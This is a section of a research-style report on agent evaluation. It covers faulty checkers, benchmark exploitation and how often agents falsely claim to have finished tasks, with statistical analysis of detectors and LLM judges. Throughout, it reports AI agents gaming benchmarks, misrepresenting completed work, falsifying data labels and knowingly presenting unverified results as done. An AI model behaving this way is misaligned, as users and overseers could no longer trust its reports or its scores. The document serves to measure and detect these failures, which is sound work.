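ShellBench, a newer benchmark, shows a similar but smaller effect. About 10% of attempts that broadly produced the right result still failed at least one safety criterion, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

Agents can also pass by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent, built to demonstrate the problem, that scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks. Ordinary evaluations also run into this problem. METR (2026), which tests new AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as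 failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, if runs with cheating were discarded. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

A checker's false-pass rate therefore depends on how the agent behaves. An agent that looks for a weakness in the checker can exploit it to pass every time, even if honest attempts at the task never trigger it.

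### Why more runs do not help

Suppose an agent truly completes a task in a share *p* of its runs, and the checker has a false-pass rate *a* and a false-fail rate *b*. The checker passes a share 1 − *b* of the completed runs and a share *a* of the others, so the measured success rate tends towards

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

With p = 0.6, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this is 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52. In 100 typical runs, the verdicts would fall like this:

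| | Checker passes | Checker fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the task | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Agent did not complete it | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

More runs only bring the measured rate closer to 52%. After 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 62%, which still includes the true value of 60%. After 10,000 runs, the interval narrows to about 51% to 53% and no longer includes the true value.

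The two kinds of error can cancel out in the measured rate. If *a* were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the measured rate would match the true rate of 60%, but 24 of the 100 verdicts would be wrong. Anyone using the verdicts to study why the agent fails would be misled, because 12 of the 40 runs marked as failures would be successes.

Errors also shrink the measured difference between agents. If the same *a* and *b* apply to two agents, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. Here that factor is 0.7, so a true lead of 10 percentage points looks like 7. The agents stay in the right order as long as the factor is positive, but the order may change if their error rates differ. If every corrupt success in the shop tasks counts as a false pass, and there are no false fails, the false-pass rate is 47% for Kimi and 62% for Mistral. That difference is large enough to put the weaker agent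 ahead.

An evaluator's errors also limit how accurately a study can count false completions. Suppose the agent in the table says "done" after every run. The evaluator would record 48 false completions, but in 12 of those runs the agent had completed the task. It would also miss 4 false completions in the runs it wrongly passed.

### One faulty test and pass^k

The formula averages over runs. In practice, a fault usually lies in one task's test, and its effect depends on the measure. The effect can be especially severe for pass^k, because one wrong rejection among the *k* runs makes the whole set count as a failure.

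| Fault in one task's test | Share of runs passed, true → measured | pass@4, true → measured | pass^4, true → measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects one of two correct solutions; the agent always succeeds and uses each half the time | 100% → 50% | 100% → 94% | 100% → 6% |
| Passes everything; the agent truly succeeds in 60% of runs | 60% → 100% | 97% → 100% | 13% → 100% |
| Rejects everything; the agent always succeeds | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

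In the first row, a faulty check makes a perfectly reliable agent look erratic, though it barely changes pass@4, the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds. In the second row, a faulty check makes an unreliable agent look perfect.

The third fault, a test that rejects every attempt, lowers all three measures equally when it affects a task the agent always completes, but the loss is a larger share of pass^k. Suppose an agent always completes three of ten tasks and completes each of the other seven half the time. Its average success rate is 65% and its pass^4 is about 34%. If the test for one of the three reliable tasks has this fault, both scores fall by 10 points. That is 15% of the average but 29% of pass^4, because pass^4 comes mostly from the tasks the agent always completes.

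The agent that does nothing gains most from this because it passes the same 38% of airline tasks on every run. Its pass^k stays at 38% as *k* grows, while a real agent's pass^k falls. If the version that Cao and colleagues used has the same share of impossible tasks, an agent that never replies would score higher on pass^4 than both Kimi (28%) and Mistral (18%).

### Finding faulty checks

An agent that does nothing takes almost no effort to run, and any task it passes needs a closer look. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the scores of trivial agents beside those of real agents. However, trivial agents expose only the crudest gaps in a checker. A test suite could fail an empty patch and still pass a plausible but wrong one, such as the PHP patch that rejected unusual inputs. Testing a checker therefore also requires wrong solutions that are nearly right.

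Running a known-good solution tests for the opposite error, in which correct work fails. If the benchmark's own reference solution fails, the task or its check is broken. Developers need to rerun this solution regularly because a task can break after release. In 12 of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a website. Rerunning the reference solution exposes such changes when they break the solution or its check. ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild a program from its behaviour, guards against both errors. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that each ProgramBench test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy one.

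Checking a test against a single reference solution cannot show that the test is too narrow. The developers' fix passes because it contains `get_annotation`. Finding this fault takes a second correct solution, written without seeing the first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* suggests a way to get one with little effort. If several separately generated programs give the same answer, and it differs from the reference answer, the developers should suspect the benchmark.

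Repeated runs also help locate faults, though they cannot correct them. If strong agents fail a seemingly easy task on every run, the task may be impossible. If they pass only the hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

Language models can now search benchmarks for faults at scale. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major issues in 25.7% of them. An automated audit of Terminal-Bench 2 found 14 of the 21 issues known from the maintainers' repairs. Only 58% of its findings matched one of those issues, although some of the rest were real faults that the maintainers had not listed. Leaving out the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%. Part of that rise could come from removing hard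 tasks, so repairing a task and running it again is better evidence of how a fault affects scores.

Human review is slower and needs people who know the subject. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, the experts who wrote the tasks read the agents' runs and output files, and a second group of reviewers checked the experts' reports. They found that 9 of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures.

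An audit can correct a success rate only if it samples passes as well as failures. In the table of 100 runs, a perfect reviewer would find that 48 of the 52 passes were right and 12 of the 48 failures were wrong, so 60 runs were actually completed. An audit of failures alone would find the 12 wrong failures but miss the 4 wrong passes, and would put the success rate at 64%. An evaluator can estimate both shares from a random sample of each group and scale them up to the size of the group.

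Reviewers also make mistakes. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two groups of people judged the same 104 runs, including every run on which two language models had disagreed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 85.6% of the 104 runs. The models found only about half as many false fails when they judged without screenshots, so an auditor needs a full record of each run.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

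## How often agents report unfinished work as done

Advani counted false completions in 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families, taken from the public τ²-Bench leaderboard. The benchmark's checker had marked 1,730 of the runs as failed, and Advani sorted these by their closing messages.

### Claims in customer service

The text patterns for success claims include "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The patterns for admissions of failure include "I cannot", and also cover handovers ("transferring you to a human") and open questions ("shall I proceed"). A failed run counts as a false completion if it matched only the success patterns (616 runs) and as an honest failure if it matched only the failure patterns (753 runs). The remaining 361 failed runs are unclear.

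A human annotator read 200 of the labelled runs, 100 of each kind, and agreed with the patterns on 183. The sample left out the unclear runs, so this agreement is not evidence about them. If every unclear run were a false completion, the total would rise from 616 to 977.

The patterns also cannot distinguish between kinds of false completion. If an agent cancels a booking against the airline's policy and writes "your booking has been cancelled", that sentence is true, but the run counts the same as one in which the agent announces a refund it never issued.

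| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False completions, share of failed runs | Honest failures, share of failed runs | Unclear, share of failed runs | False completions, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 10.5% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |
| Total | 9,876 | 1,730 | 35.6% | 43.5% | 20.9% | 6.2% |

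The same 616 runs, in which agents failed but claimed completion, make up 35.6% of the failures but only 6.2% of all runs, because the agents completed 82% of the tasks. Advani did not label the successful runs, so the share of completion claims that were false is unknown. It is at least 7.0%, the share if every successful run ended with a claim.

In Advani's results, the share of failed runs that include a false claim ranges from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The two Claude models are at 30% to 35%, and the Gemini and GLM models are at roughly 40% to 50%. Some of this spread may reflect which tasks each model failed, since telecom failures rarely include a false claim. An agent that made false claims at the average rate for each domain would have an overall rate of about 13% if it failed 50 airline tasks and 150 telecom tasks, but about 35% if those numbers were reversed.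 The mix of tasks cannot explain Qwen's 79%, however, because that is far above the average in any domain.

### Does a customer who can check prevent false claims?

In the telecom domain, where the simulated customer has a phone and can test whether it works, Advani found only 15 false completions among 442 failed runs. Advani hypothesizes that false claims are rare there because someone other than the agent can check the result. If this is right, developers could reduce false completions by giving users a way to check the agent's work.

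The data are not enough to establish this, because telecom is the only domain with such a customer and is different in other ways too. For example, its tasks are repairs, so an agent has an obvious reason not to claim success if the phone still has no signal. An agent that has misread a refund rule gets no such warning.

The text patterns may also work less well for telecom. Several of them name refunds, bookings or cancellations, and a message such as "your mobile data is working again" matches neither set. Some of the unclear telecom runs could therefore be false completions, but even if all of them were, the share would be about 21%, less than half the airline figure. The human check is little help here, because the sample followed the proportions of the three domains and so would have included only two or three telecom runs labelled as false completions.

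A better test would keep the telecom tasks and take away the customer's view of the phone. If false claims then became much more common, the customer's ability to check would be the likely reason they are rare now.

### An older set of agents

Advani's second set of runs comes from AppWorld, where agents report their status in a separate field, which removes the need to interpret prose. Of 1,879 failed runs with a usable status, 1,425 (75.8%) were false completions.

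That rate covers a narrow group of agents, built on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are all several generations old. It excludes the two agent designs that always reported success, as well as 1,042 runs in which the other two designs wrote no status. If all 1,042 of those runs had failed, including them would make false completions about 49% of the failures.

The two AppWorld agent designs in the count wrote "success" in 2,014 runs, and 71% of those claims were false. That is about ten times the τ²-Bench minimum of 7%, largely because the AppWorld agents seldom succeeded. The difference does not show that they were ten times as likely to misreport a failure.

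False completion made up a larger share of failures on easy tasks (88%) than on medium (76%) or hard ones (70%). On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On hard tasks, the averages were 51 calls before a false claim and 34 before an admission, so giving up early cannot fully explain false completion. The share also differed between apps, at 94.5% for Spotify and 65.2% for Amazon. Advani points out that Amazon tasks require orders and payments, where a failure is harder to hide, while Spotify tasks mostly involve reading data.

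### When agents can stop without claiming success

In CodeActionBench, the benchmark of simulated robot tasks, an agent ends its run with a call that includes a true-or-false field for success, so it can report failure as easily as success. The agent never receives the checker's verdict. Lyu and colleagues published a full breakdown of claims for three pairings of model and harness, with 75 runs each.

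| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, benchmark's harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| False completions | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Honest failures | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed runs with no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| False completions, share of failed runs | 15% | 34% | 27% |
| False completions, share of failed runs with a claim | 18% | 48% | 48% |
| False completions, share of completion claims | 5% | 27% | 27% |

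Opus 5 appears more honest under Claude Code, where it falsely reported completion in 27% of failed runs, than under the benchmark's own harness, where it did so in 34%. The difference disappears when counting only runs in which the agent made a claim, because more of the failed runs under Claude Code hit a limit before the agent made one. Claude Sonnet 5, an extreme case, made no claim in 70 of its 75 runs, so a low false-completion rate would be very weak evidence of its honesty.

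GPT-6 Astra failed less often than Opus 5. When it did fail, it usually admitted it, and at a higher rate than Opus 5. But the comparison of honesty covers only the failed runs in which the agent said whether it had finished, 17 for Astra and 27 for Opus 5 under the benchmark's harness. Several of these runs are repeats of the same task, so the difference in honesty is only suggestive.

Chen and colleagues' VIGIL benchmark gives each model two scores over 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. *W* is the share of episodes in which the house ends in the required state. *B* is the share in which the house ends in that state and the agent also ends with a correct report. *W* − *B* is the share in which the agent reaches the goal but does not end with a correct report.

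This gap does not measure how often agents falsely report completion. An agent that ended every manipulation task by reporting success would have a gap of zero on those tasks, even though it would make a false claim every time it failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest scores of the ten models in the main comparison, with a *W* of 57.7% and a *B* of 56.4%, but the 1.3-point gap does not show what it reported in the other 42% of episodes.

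Chen and colleagues count false reports and missing reports separately. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 produced many false reports, while InternVL3.5-38B and one version of Qwen3-VL-32B more often failed to report at all. A single success rate would hide this difference, and a developer would need a different remedy for each problem.

### Mistaking a working command for a finished job

False completion also occurs in work where the agent can inspect everything it has made. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) asked agents to install a tool that looks for faults in programs, build an open-source project and run the tool on it. They tested four agent designs with four language models on 35 pairings of tool and project. To succeed, an agent had to leave evidence that the tool had analysed the project, such as warnings that mention the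 project's files.

The researchers built a working setup by hand for every pairing, then reran what each agent had produced and compared the output with their own. The agents consistently reported more successes than the researchers could verify. Part of the difference may come from the rerun, since an analysis that worked in the agent's environment could fail the second time.

Many of the false successes began with a command that ran without an error. Some agents installed a tool, checked its version number or help page, and declared the task done. Others ran the tool on a tiny example file, or built the project and skipped the analysis. One agent made the opposite mistake. It had obtained three genuine warnings from the tool, but it treated its software environment as broken because of an outdated message about cleaning it up, and never recognised that it had succeeded.

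### Tasks that no agent can complete

False completion reports are much easier to measure when the task is impossible. Every claim of completion is then false, so nobody has to inspect the end state. Every run also fails, so the rate of false reports among failed runs equals the rate among all runs.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave a version of it an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.4, and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo saw no deceptive actions from GPT-5.5 in its other tests of covert behaviour, so the 29% rate may depend heavily on the details of this one task.

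Apollo's results in the system card for GPT-6 Astra do not include this task, so they cannot show whether the rate has come down. OpenAI (2026) reports two of its own tests there that come close:

- In coding tasks that OpenAI had selected because they tempt a model to be dishonest, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. This includes false statements about completed actions, about checks and about work supposedly still going on in the background.
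- In tasks that would normally need a web search, with the search tool unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

Both comparisons show a large improvement from one model to the next. They used the models' highest reasoning setting and left out the standard instructions that OpenAI adds to its products to discourage such behaviour, so the rates will not match those in ordinary use. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also covers a related fault, misleading claims about the model's own capabilities. The rate was 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

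In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be undergoing a test. Apollo had only three days for its work, and it does not consider the low rates in Astra's tests substantial evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

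The nearest evidence for ordinary use is a simulation in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent the completion of its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. This evidence is weaker than it may look because OpenAI tested many kinds of behaviour at a lenient threshold (a 10% chance of a false alarm for each) and did not correct for testing so many.

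### Why agents make false claims

An agent may report unfinished work as done because it misread the state of the task and believes it succeeded. It may treat "done" as the normal way to stop, whatever the outcome. Its training may have rewarded confident endings. Its reasoning may also show that the work is unfinished even though it reports success. More than one of these can apply to the same run.

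Models sometimes misread an object's state, at least when they have only camera images. The most direct evidence comes from the VIGIL tasks in which the agent only has to look at a visible object and report, for example, whether it is on or off. The agent has no work of its own to misrepresent in these tasks, but GPT-5.4 still ended with a correct report in only 72% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 46%.

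The robot results look harder to explain in this way, because the errors go almost entirely in one direction. Across the three pairings in the table, agents wrongly claimed success in 27 of the 67 failed runs that ended with a claim, but they almost never reported a success as a failure. This could be a bias towards good news, but unbiased errors in reading the state could produce the same pattern, because an agent keeps working until it judges the work finished. If it has an independent 10% chance of mistaking unfinished work for finished at each check, and it checks five times while the work is still unfinished, the chance that it stops too early is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If it mistakes finished work for unfinished, it usually only has to check again.

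Chen and colleagues told agents whether each action had worked. More agents reached the goal, but reports improved only for models whose reports already tended to match the state of the house. This is evidence against a simple lack of feedback as the cause of false reports. Misreading could still be a cause, since an agent can know that an action worked and still misjudge whether the whole task is complete.

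The test with the missing search tool distinguishes the explanations better, because trying to search reveals that the tool is unavailable. If the model's final message then omits this, the omission is hard to explain as a misreading of the state.

In AppWorld, agents report unfinished work as done partly because they treat "done" as the way to stop. Two agent designs never wrote "fail" in 4,680 runs, while two others, with models from the same families, wrote it 454 times. The design of the agent must therefore affect whether it reports failure at all.

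The lack of an easy way to admit failure cannot explain the robot results, because those agents could stop by reporting failure and did so in 40 runs that had failed. Opus 5 still claimed success in almost half of the failed runs in which it made a claim. No study here ran the same agent both with and without an easy way to admit failure, which would show how many false claims of success come from the lack of one.

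Training can reward a model for reporting unfinished work as done. Suppose the model earns 1 point for each run that a grader passes and 0 otherwise. The grader passes a share *a* of failed runs when the model claims success, and none when it admits failure. On tasks the model cannot complete, a false claim earns *a* points on average and an admission earns 0. Training would therefore favour false claims whenever *a* is above zero.

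A program that checks only the end state gives both runs zero, so it neither creates this pressure nor rewards honesty. A language model that grades the transcript is more likely to create it, because Advani found that such judges tend to treat confident closing messages as evidence of completion.

The argument is plausible, but none of these studies changed only a model's training. The differences between successive OpenAI models show that how a company builds a model can change the rate severalfold, but they don't show which part of the process is responsible.

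Training a model to reason at length does not have a consistent effect either. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, had the highest false-completion rate in Advani's customer-service data. It reasoned that the requested action should have worked and did not check whether it had. In VIGIL, by contrast, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B reached the goal less often than the standard version (30.7% against 39.2%), but it more often reached the goal and correctly reported doing so (26.4% against 18.9%).

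Evidence that models knowingly misreport unfinished work comes from their reasoning traces, the text they write before answering. OpenAI found that on impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes. GPT-5.6 Sol did this less. In its reasoning, it tended to treat the broken tools as a temporary problem, or even planned to be open about them, but its final answer could still present unverified work as complete.

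OpenAI also describes a case from its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. According to OpenAI's monitoring system, the model knew that it had not. When a user challenged the claim, the model found that the script had simply inserted the expected answer. This case shows that a model can knowingly misreport its work, but one case cannot show what share of false reports are made knowingly.

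A trace can show that an agent knowingly misreported its work, but the absence of such an admission does not prove that the agent was sincere. This limit matters more with newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models, and that the model can do more without writing any reasoning. Researchers therefore have to rely more on behaviour, for example by comparing the model's claims on tasks where the tools report a failure plainly with its claims on tasks where they do not.

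## Detecting false completion from the transcript

Outside a benchmark, an operator looking for false completions often has only the trajectories. A trained detector can learn which words or tool calls tend to accompany false claims and rank the trajectories accordingly. An LLM judge can give a verdict on each run. Advani compared the two on the runs counted in the previous section and concluded that detectors are far better. Part of that comparison has an arithmetical flaw, and other judges have since done much better than the ones Advani tested.

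### How the detectors work

Advani trained the customer-service detectors to distinguish the 616 false completions from the 8,146 runs that the benchmark's checker had passed, leaving out honest failures and unclear runs. The main version uses only the agent's closing message.

The program first splits the message into single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so "refund has been processed" yields "refund", "has been", "been processed" and so on. It keeps up to 30,000 of these terms. It then gives each one a weight called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which is high when a term is common in this message but rare in others. For a term that occurs *f* times in the message and appears in *n* of the *N* training messages, the weight is roughly

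(1 + ln f) × (1 + ln(N/n)).

A term that occurs once in a message gets a weight of 1.7 if half of all messages contain it, and 7.9 if one in a thousand does.

A classifier then turns the weights into a probability that the claim is false. Logistic regression multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds the results to get *s*, and returns 1/(1 + e^−s). Advani's other main classifier uses 300 small boosted decision trees. Each tree applies up to six yes-or-no tests in sequence to the weights and corrects errors left by the trees before it. For comparison, Advani trained a neural network with 184 million parameters.

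For AppWorld, the "words" are the agent's calls to the apps, such as reading a list of Venmo transactions or placing an Amazon order. A pair is two calls in a row.

The detectors are cheap to run. Scoring a run takes about a millisecond, while a call to an LLM judge takes about four seconds.

### Familiar and unfamiliar runs

Advani scores the detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen false completion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Suppose three false completions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four successes score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The false completion has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

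| Customer-service test runs | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all runs | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Models absent from training | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Tasks absent from training | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Airline after training without it, and shop likewise (average) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

In the random sample, the detector has usually seen other runs of the same task, so it can learn which tasks agents tend to fail. Its scores fall when the tasks are new, and fall much further when the domain is new, where it ranks about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. The vocabulary of flight bookings is evidently little help in judging runs about product returns.

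Adding labelled examples from the new domain to the training data can help. With 100 false completions and 100 honest failures added, Advani raised logistic regression's score to 0.83, though the boosted trees got worse. But if about 10% of runs are false completions, as in the airline and shop domains, finding 100 of them means checking about 1,000 runs by some other method.

Even the detector's score on unseen tasks may be inflated. Only 15 of the 616 false completions come from telecom, compared with 3,608 of the 8,146 successes. A detector that checked only whether a conversation was from telecom would therefore reach an AUROC of 0.71 on the pooled runs.

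The test may also be circular, because text patterns in the closing message define a false completion and the detector reads the same message. When Advani removed the 30 most important terms, the score barely changed (0.940 to 0.939), and a detector trained on everything except the closing message still reached 0.924. These results are reassuring, but only false completions had to match the patterns. A stricter test would compare them with successes that use the same confident phrases.

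The AppWorld detector scores even higher, with an AUROC of 0.95 on unseen tasks, but its data contain only the 1,879 failed runs. It separates failed agents that wrote "success" from those that wrote "fail", which the status field already shows. The score doesn't show whether the detector can tell a false claim of success from a true one.

A text detector's accuracy can also depend on factors unrelated to the agent, such as which model plays the customer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied silent failures on τ-bench, including runs in which the agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human. One of their detectors measures how far a run's text is from the text of known successes. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when a different model did. Counting the agent's steps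 reached 0.72 on their main set of 660 runs.

The paper's best single detector uses the agent's activations, which are the numbers inside the neural network as it chooses its next action. It reached an AUROC of 0.79 on the same runs and performed similarly when the customer model changed, but its AUROC fell to 0.62 on failures without any tool error. Only an operator with access to the model's internals can use it.

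### Advani's test of LLM judges

For the judges, Advani drew 295 customer-service runs with false completions, successes and honest failures in roughly equal numbers. Five models judged them: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge saw the runs under five prompts:

- the full trajectory
- the trajectory without the agent's closing message
- the full trajectory with a checklist of things to verify
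- only the customer's requests, the tool calls and the tool results
- the full trajectory with an instruction to go through it turn by turn.

The judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was in that verdict, and Advani turned the answer into a score. The best of the 25 combinations, Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, reached an AUROC of 0.64. Most were between 0.5 and 0.6, and some were below 0.5.

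Advani attributes this to confident wording. Removing the closing message did improve four of the five judges, raising Sonnet from 0.58 to 0.64. Judges also rated false completions as more complete than honest failures, although neither kind of run had succeeded. Part of this difference could be real, since an agent that claims success may have done more of the work than one that gives up. The AUROC for this comparison was between 0.18 and 0.30, where a judge that recognised every failure equally well would score 0.5. Both groups had also failed on AppWorld, so the judges' best AUROC there, 0.54, is weak evidence that they are poor at spotting failure.

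In a small experiment, Advani took 50 failed runs in which the agent had not claimed success and had GPT-4o rewrite only the closing message so that it claimed success. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%). Confident wording alone can therefore mislead a judge, though in most of these runs it did not.

The detector also did poorly on the 50 rewritten runs. The rewriting made each run a false completion by definition, but it raised the detector's estimate above one half in only 10 of them. The detector was trained on messages written by other models, and it appears to have missed most of the false claims when GPT-4o phrased them.

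The judges also did badly without the closing message, so its wording cannot be the whole problem. Advani then gave three of them the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions. A judge could have compared that list with the agent's tool calls, which is close to what the checker does, but Sonnet still reached only 0.63. Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it.

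That is a fair reading for these judges, but the test was narrow. The two reasoning models never received the specification, and the prompt told the others to reply with only a single line, so they could not work through the comparison in writing. All five models are also old. The result is good evidence against asking such a model for a quick verdict, but much weaker evidence about judges in general.

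### Do detectors catch four to eight times as many?

Advani claims that a detector finds four to eight times as many false completions as the best judge for the same amount of human review. The comparison assumes people review a fixed share of runs, starting with the most suspicious. *Recall* is the share of all false completions that reviewers find, and *precision* is the share of reviewed runs that are false completions.

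| Share of runs flagged | Detector: recall, precision | Judge: recall, precision | Highest recall possible in the judge's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51%, 72% | 6%, 56% | 11% |
| 10% | 72%, 50% | 13%, 58% | 22% |
| 20% | 89%, 31% | 25%, 55% | 45% |

These figures cannot describe the same set of runs. The share of false completions in the data must equal the share flagged, times precision, divided by recall. At a 10% flag rate, that share would be about 7% based on the detector's figures (0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72) and about 45% based on the judge's (0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13).

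The detector's 7% matches the full data, in which 616 of 8,762 runs are false completions. The judge's figures fit a smaller set of 190 runs with 85 false completions, in which 5 of 9, 11 of 19 and 21 of 38 flags were correct. Those 190 runs and the 105 honest failures add up to 295, the size of the judges' sample. Advani does not mention the mismatch between the two sets of runs in the appendix.

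The mismatch matters because false completions make up 45% of the data, so a review of 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them. By this method, the detector would seem more than three times as good as a perfect judge.

When the judge flagged 19 runs, it caught 13% of the false completions and wrongly flagged 8% of the successes. As a rough correction, applying those rates to data in which 7% of runs are false completions gives a recall of about 16% at a 10% flag rate. The detector's 72% would then be four or five times as high, so the claim might be about right for familiar tasks. But the 72% is consistent with the AUROC of 0.94 from the random sample, and the AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.83. If the scores for false completions and successes follow bell curves of equal width, the lower AUROC implies a recall of about 45%, roughly three times the judge's. Nobody has measured either ratio,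 and the judge's recall is estimated from 11 correct flags.

The difference in AUROC still holds because AUROC compares one false completion with one success at a time, so it does not depend on how many of each the data contain. The detector reached 0.83 both on unseen tasks and on the judges' sample, while the best judge reached 0.64. Advani does not say whether the detector had trained on some of the runs in that sample. The detector is better than the judges at ranking customer-service runs in domains it was trained on, but this advantage could disappear in a new domain, where its AUROC is below 0.7.

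### A judge that can see the result

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for robot tasks. Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, controlled simulated robot arms on 30 tasks, such as standing up a chain of dominoes or finding a fake coin with a balance. Claude Code claimed completion in 82% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 71%. Of all their completion claims, 26% and 22% were false, respectively.

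The researchers then used GPT-6 Astra as a judge. They gave it, in a fresh context, the instruction and the last camera images the agent had received before declaring the task done. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and confirmed 95.4% of its true ones. For Codex, the figures were 80.9% and 98.7%.

In one run, Codex had to build a chain of dominoes that would topple towards a bell. It reported that it had placed the four dominoes in a chain, and mentioned that a blue one had fallen over. The judge saw the same picture and noted that the fallen domino broke the chain. Codex runs on the same model as the judge, so a lack of visual ability does not explain why it drew the wrong conclusion from the picture.

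Bai and colleagues' choice of tasks helps the judge. They kept 23 of the 30, leaving out one that neither agent solved and six on which the final picture does not clearly show the outcome and the judge rejected many true completions. One of the excluded tasks, for example, is to play a tune. This selection suits their purpose of finding out whether agents overlook visible failures, but it means that 70.2% and 80.9% are rates for tasks whose result can be seen.

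This largely explains why the robot judge did much better than Advani's. A picture of the finished scene is direct evidence of the end state. The customer-service judges had to infer the final state of the database from a conversation, and a simulated customer can seem just as satisfied when the agent has returned the wrong item. The robot judge also never read the agent's claim, so confident wording could not influence it, and it was a much newer model. No study has separated the effects of these three differences.

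It also matters what the judge is asked, because every step can succeed while the task as a whole fails. For example, an agent can place each domino correctly and still leave a gap in the chain. When Bai and colleagues had a program tell Claude Code whether each grasp or placement had worked, the share of its failed runs that ended in a completion claim fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

### What makes a judge reliable

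Researchers have tested judges most thoroughly on agents that operate websites, phones and desktop software, whose trajectories include screenshots. Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs by web agents for *AgentRewardBench*. No judge exceeded 70% precision, so the experts considered at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed to be failures.

Later judges select the evidence more carefully. The judge that comes with the WebVoyager benchmark receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge leaves out the final answer, which may be false. It lists the task's key requirements, scores each screenshot for relevance, and gives the model the most relevant few along with the agent's actions. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) introduced the Universal Verifier in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. It writes separate criteria for the task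 before seeing the run, picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and relies on the screenshots when they contradict the agent's claims. The researchers compared all three judges' verdicts with human verdicts on two sets of runs, one labelled by their own experts at Microsoft and one by outside annotators.

| Judge and model | Failed runs passed: own set, outside set | Successful runs rejected: own set, outside set |
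|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

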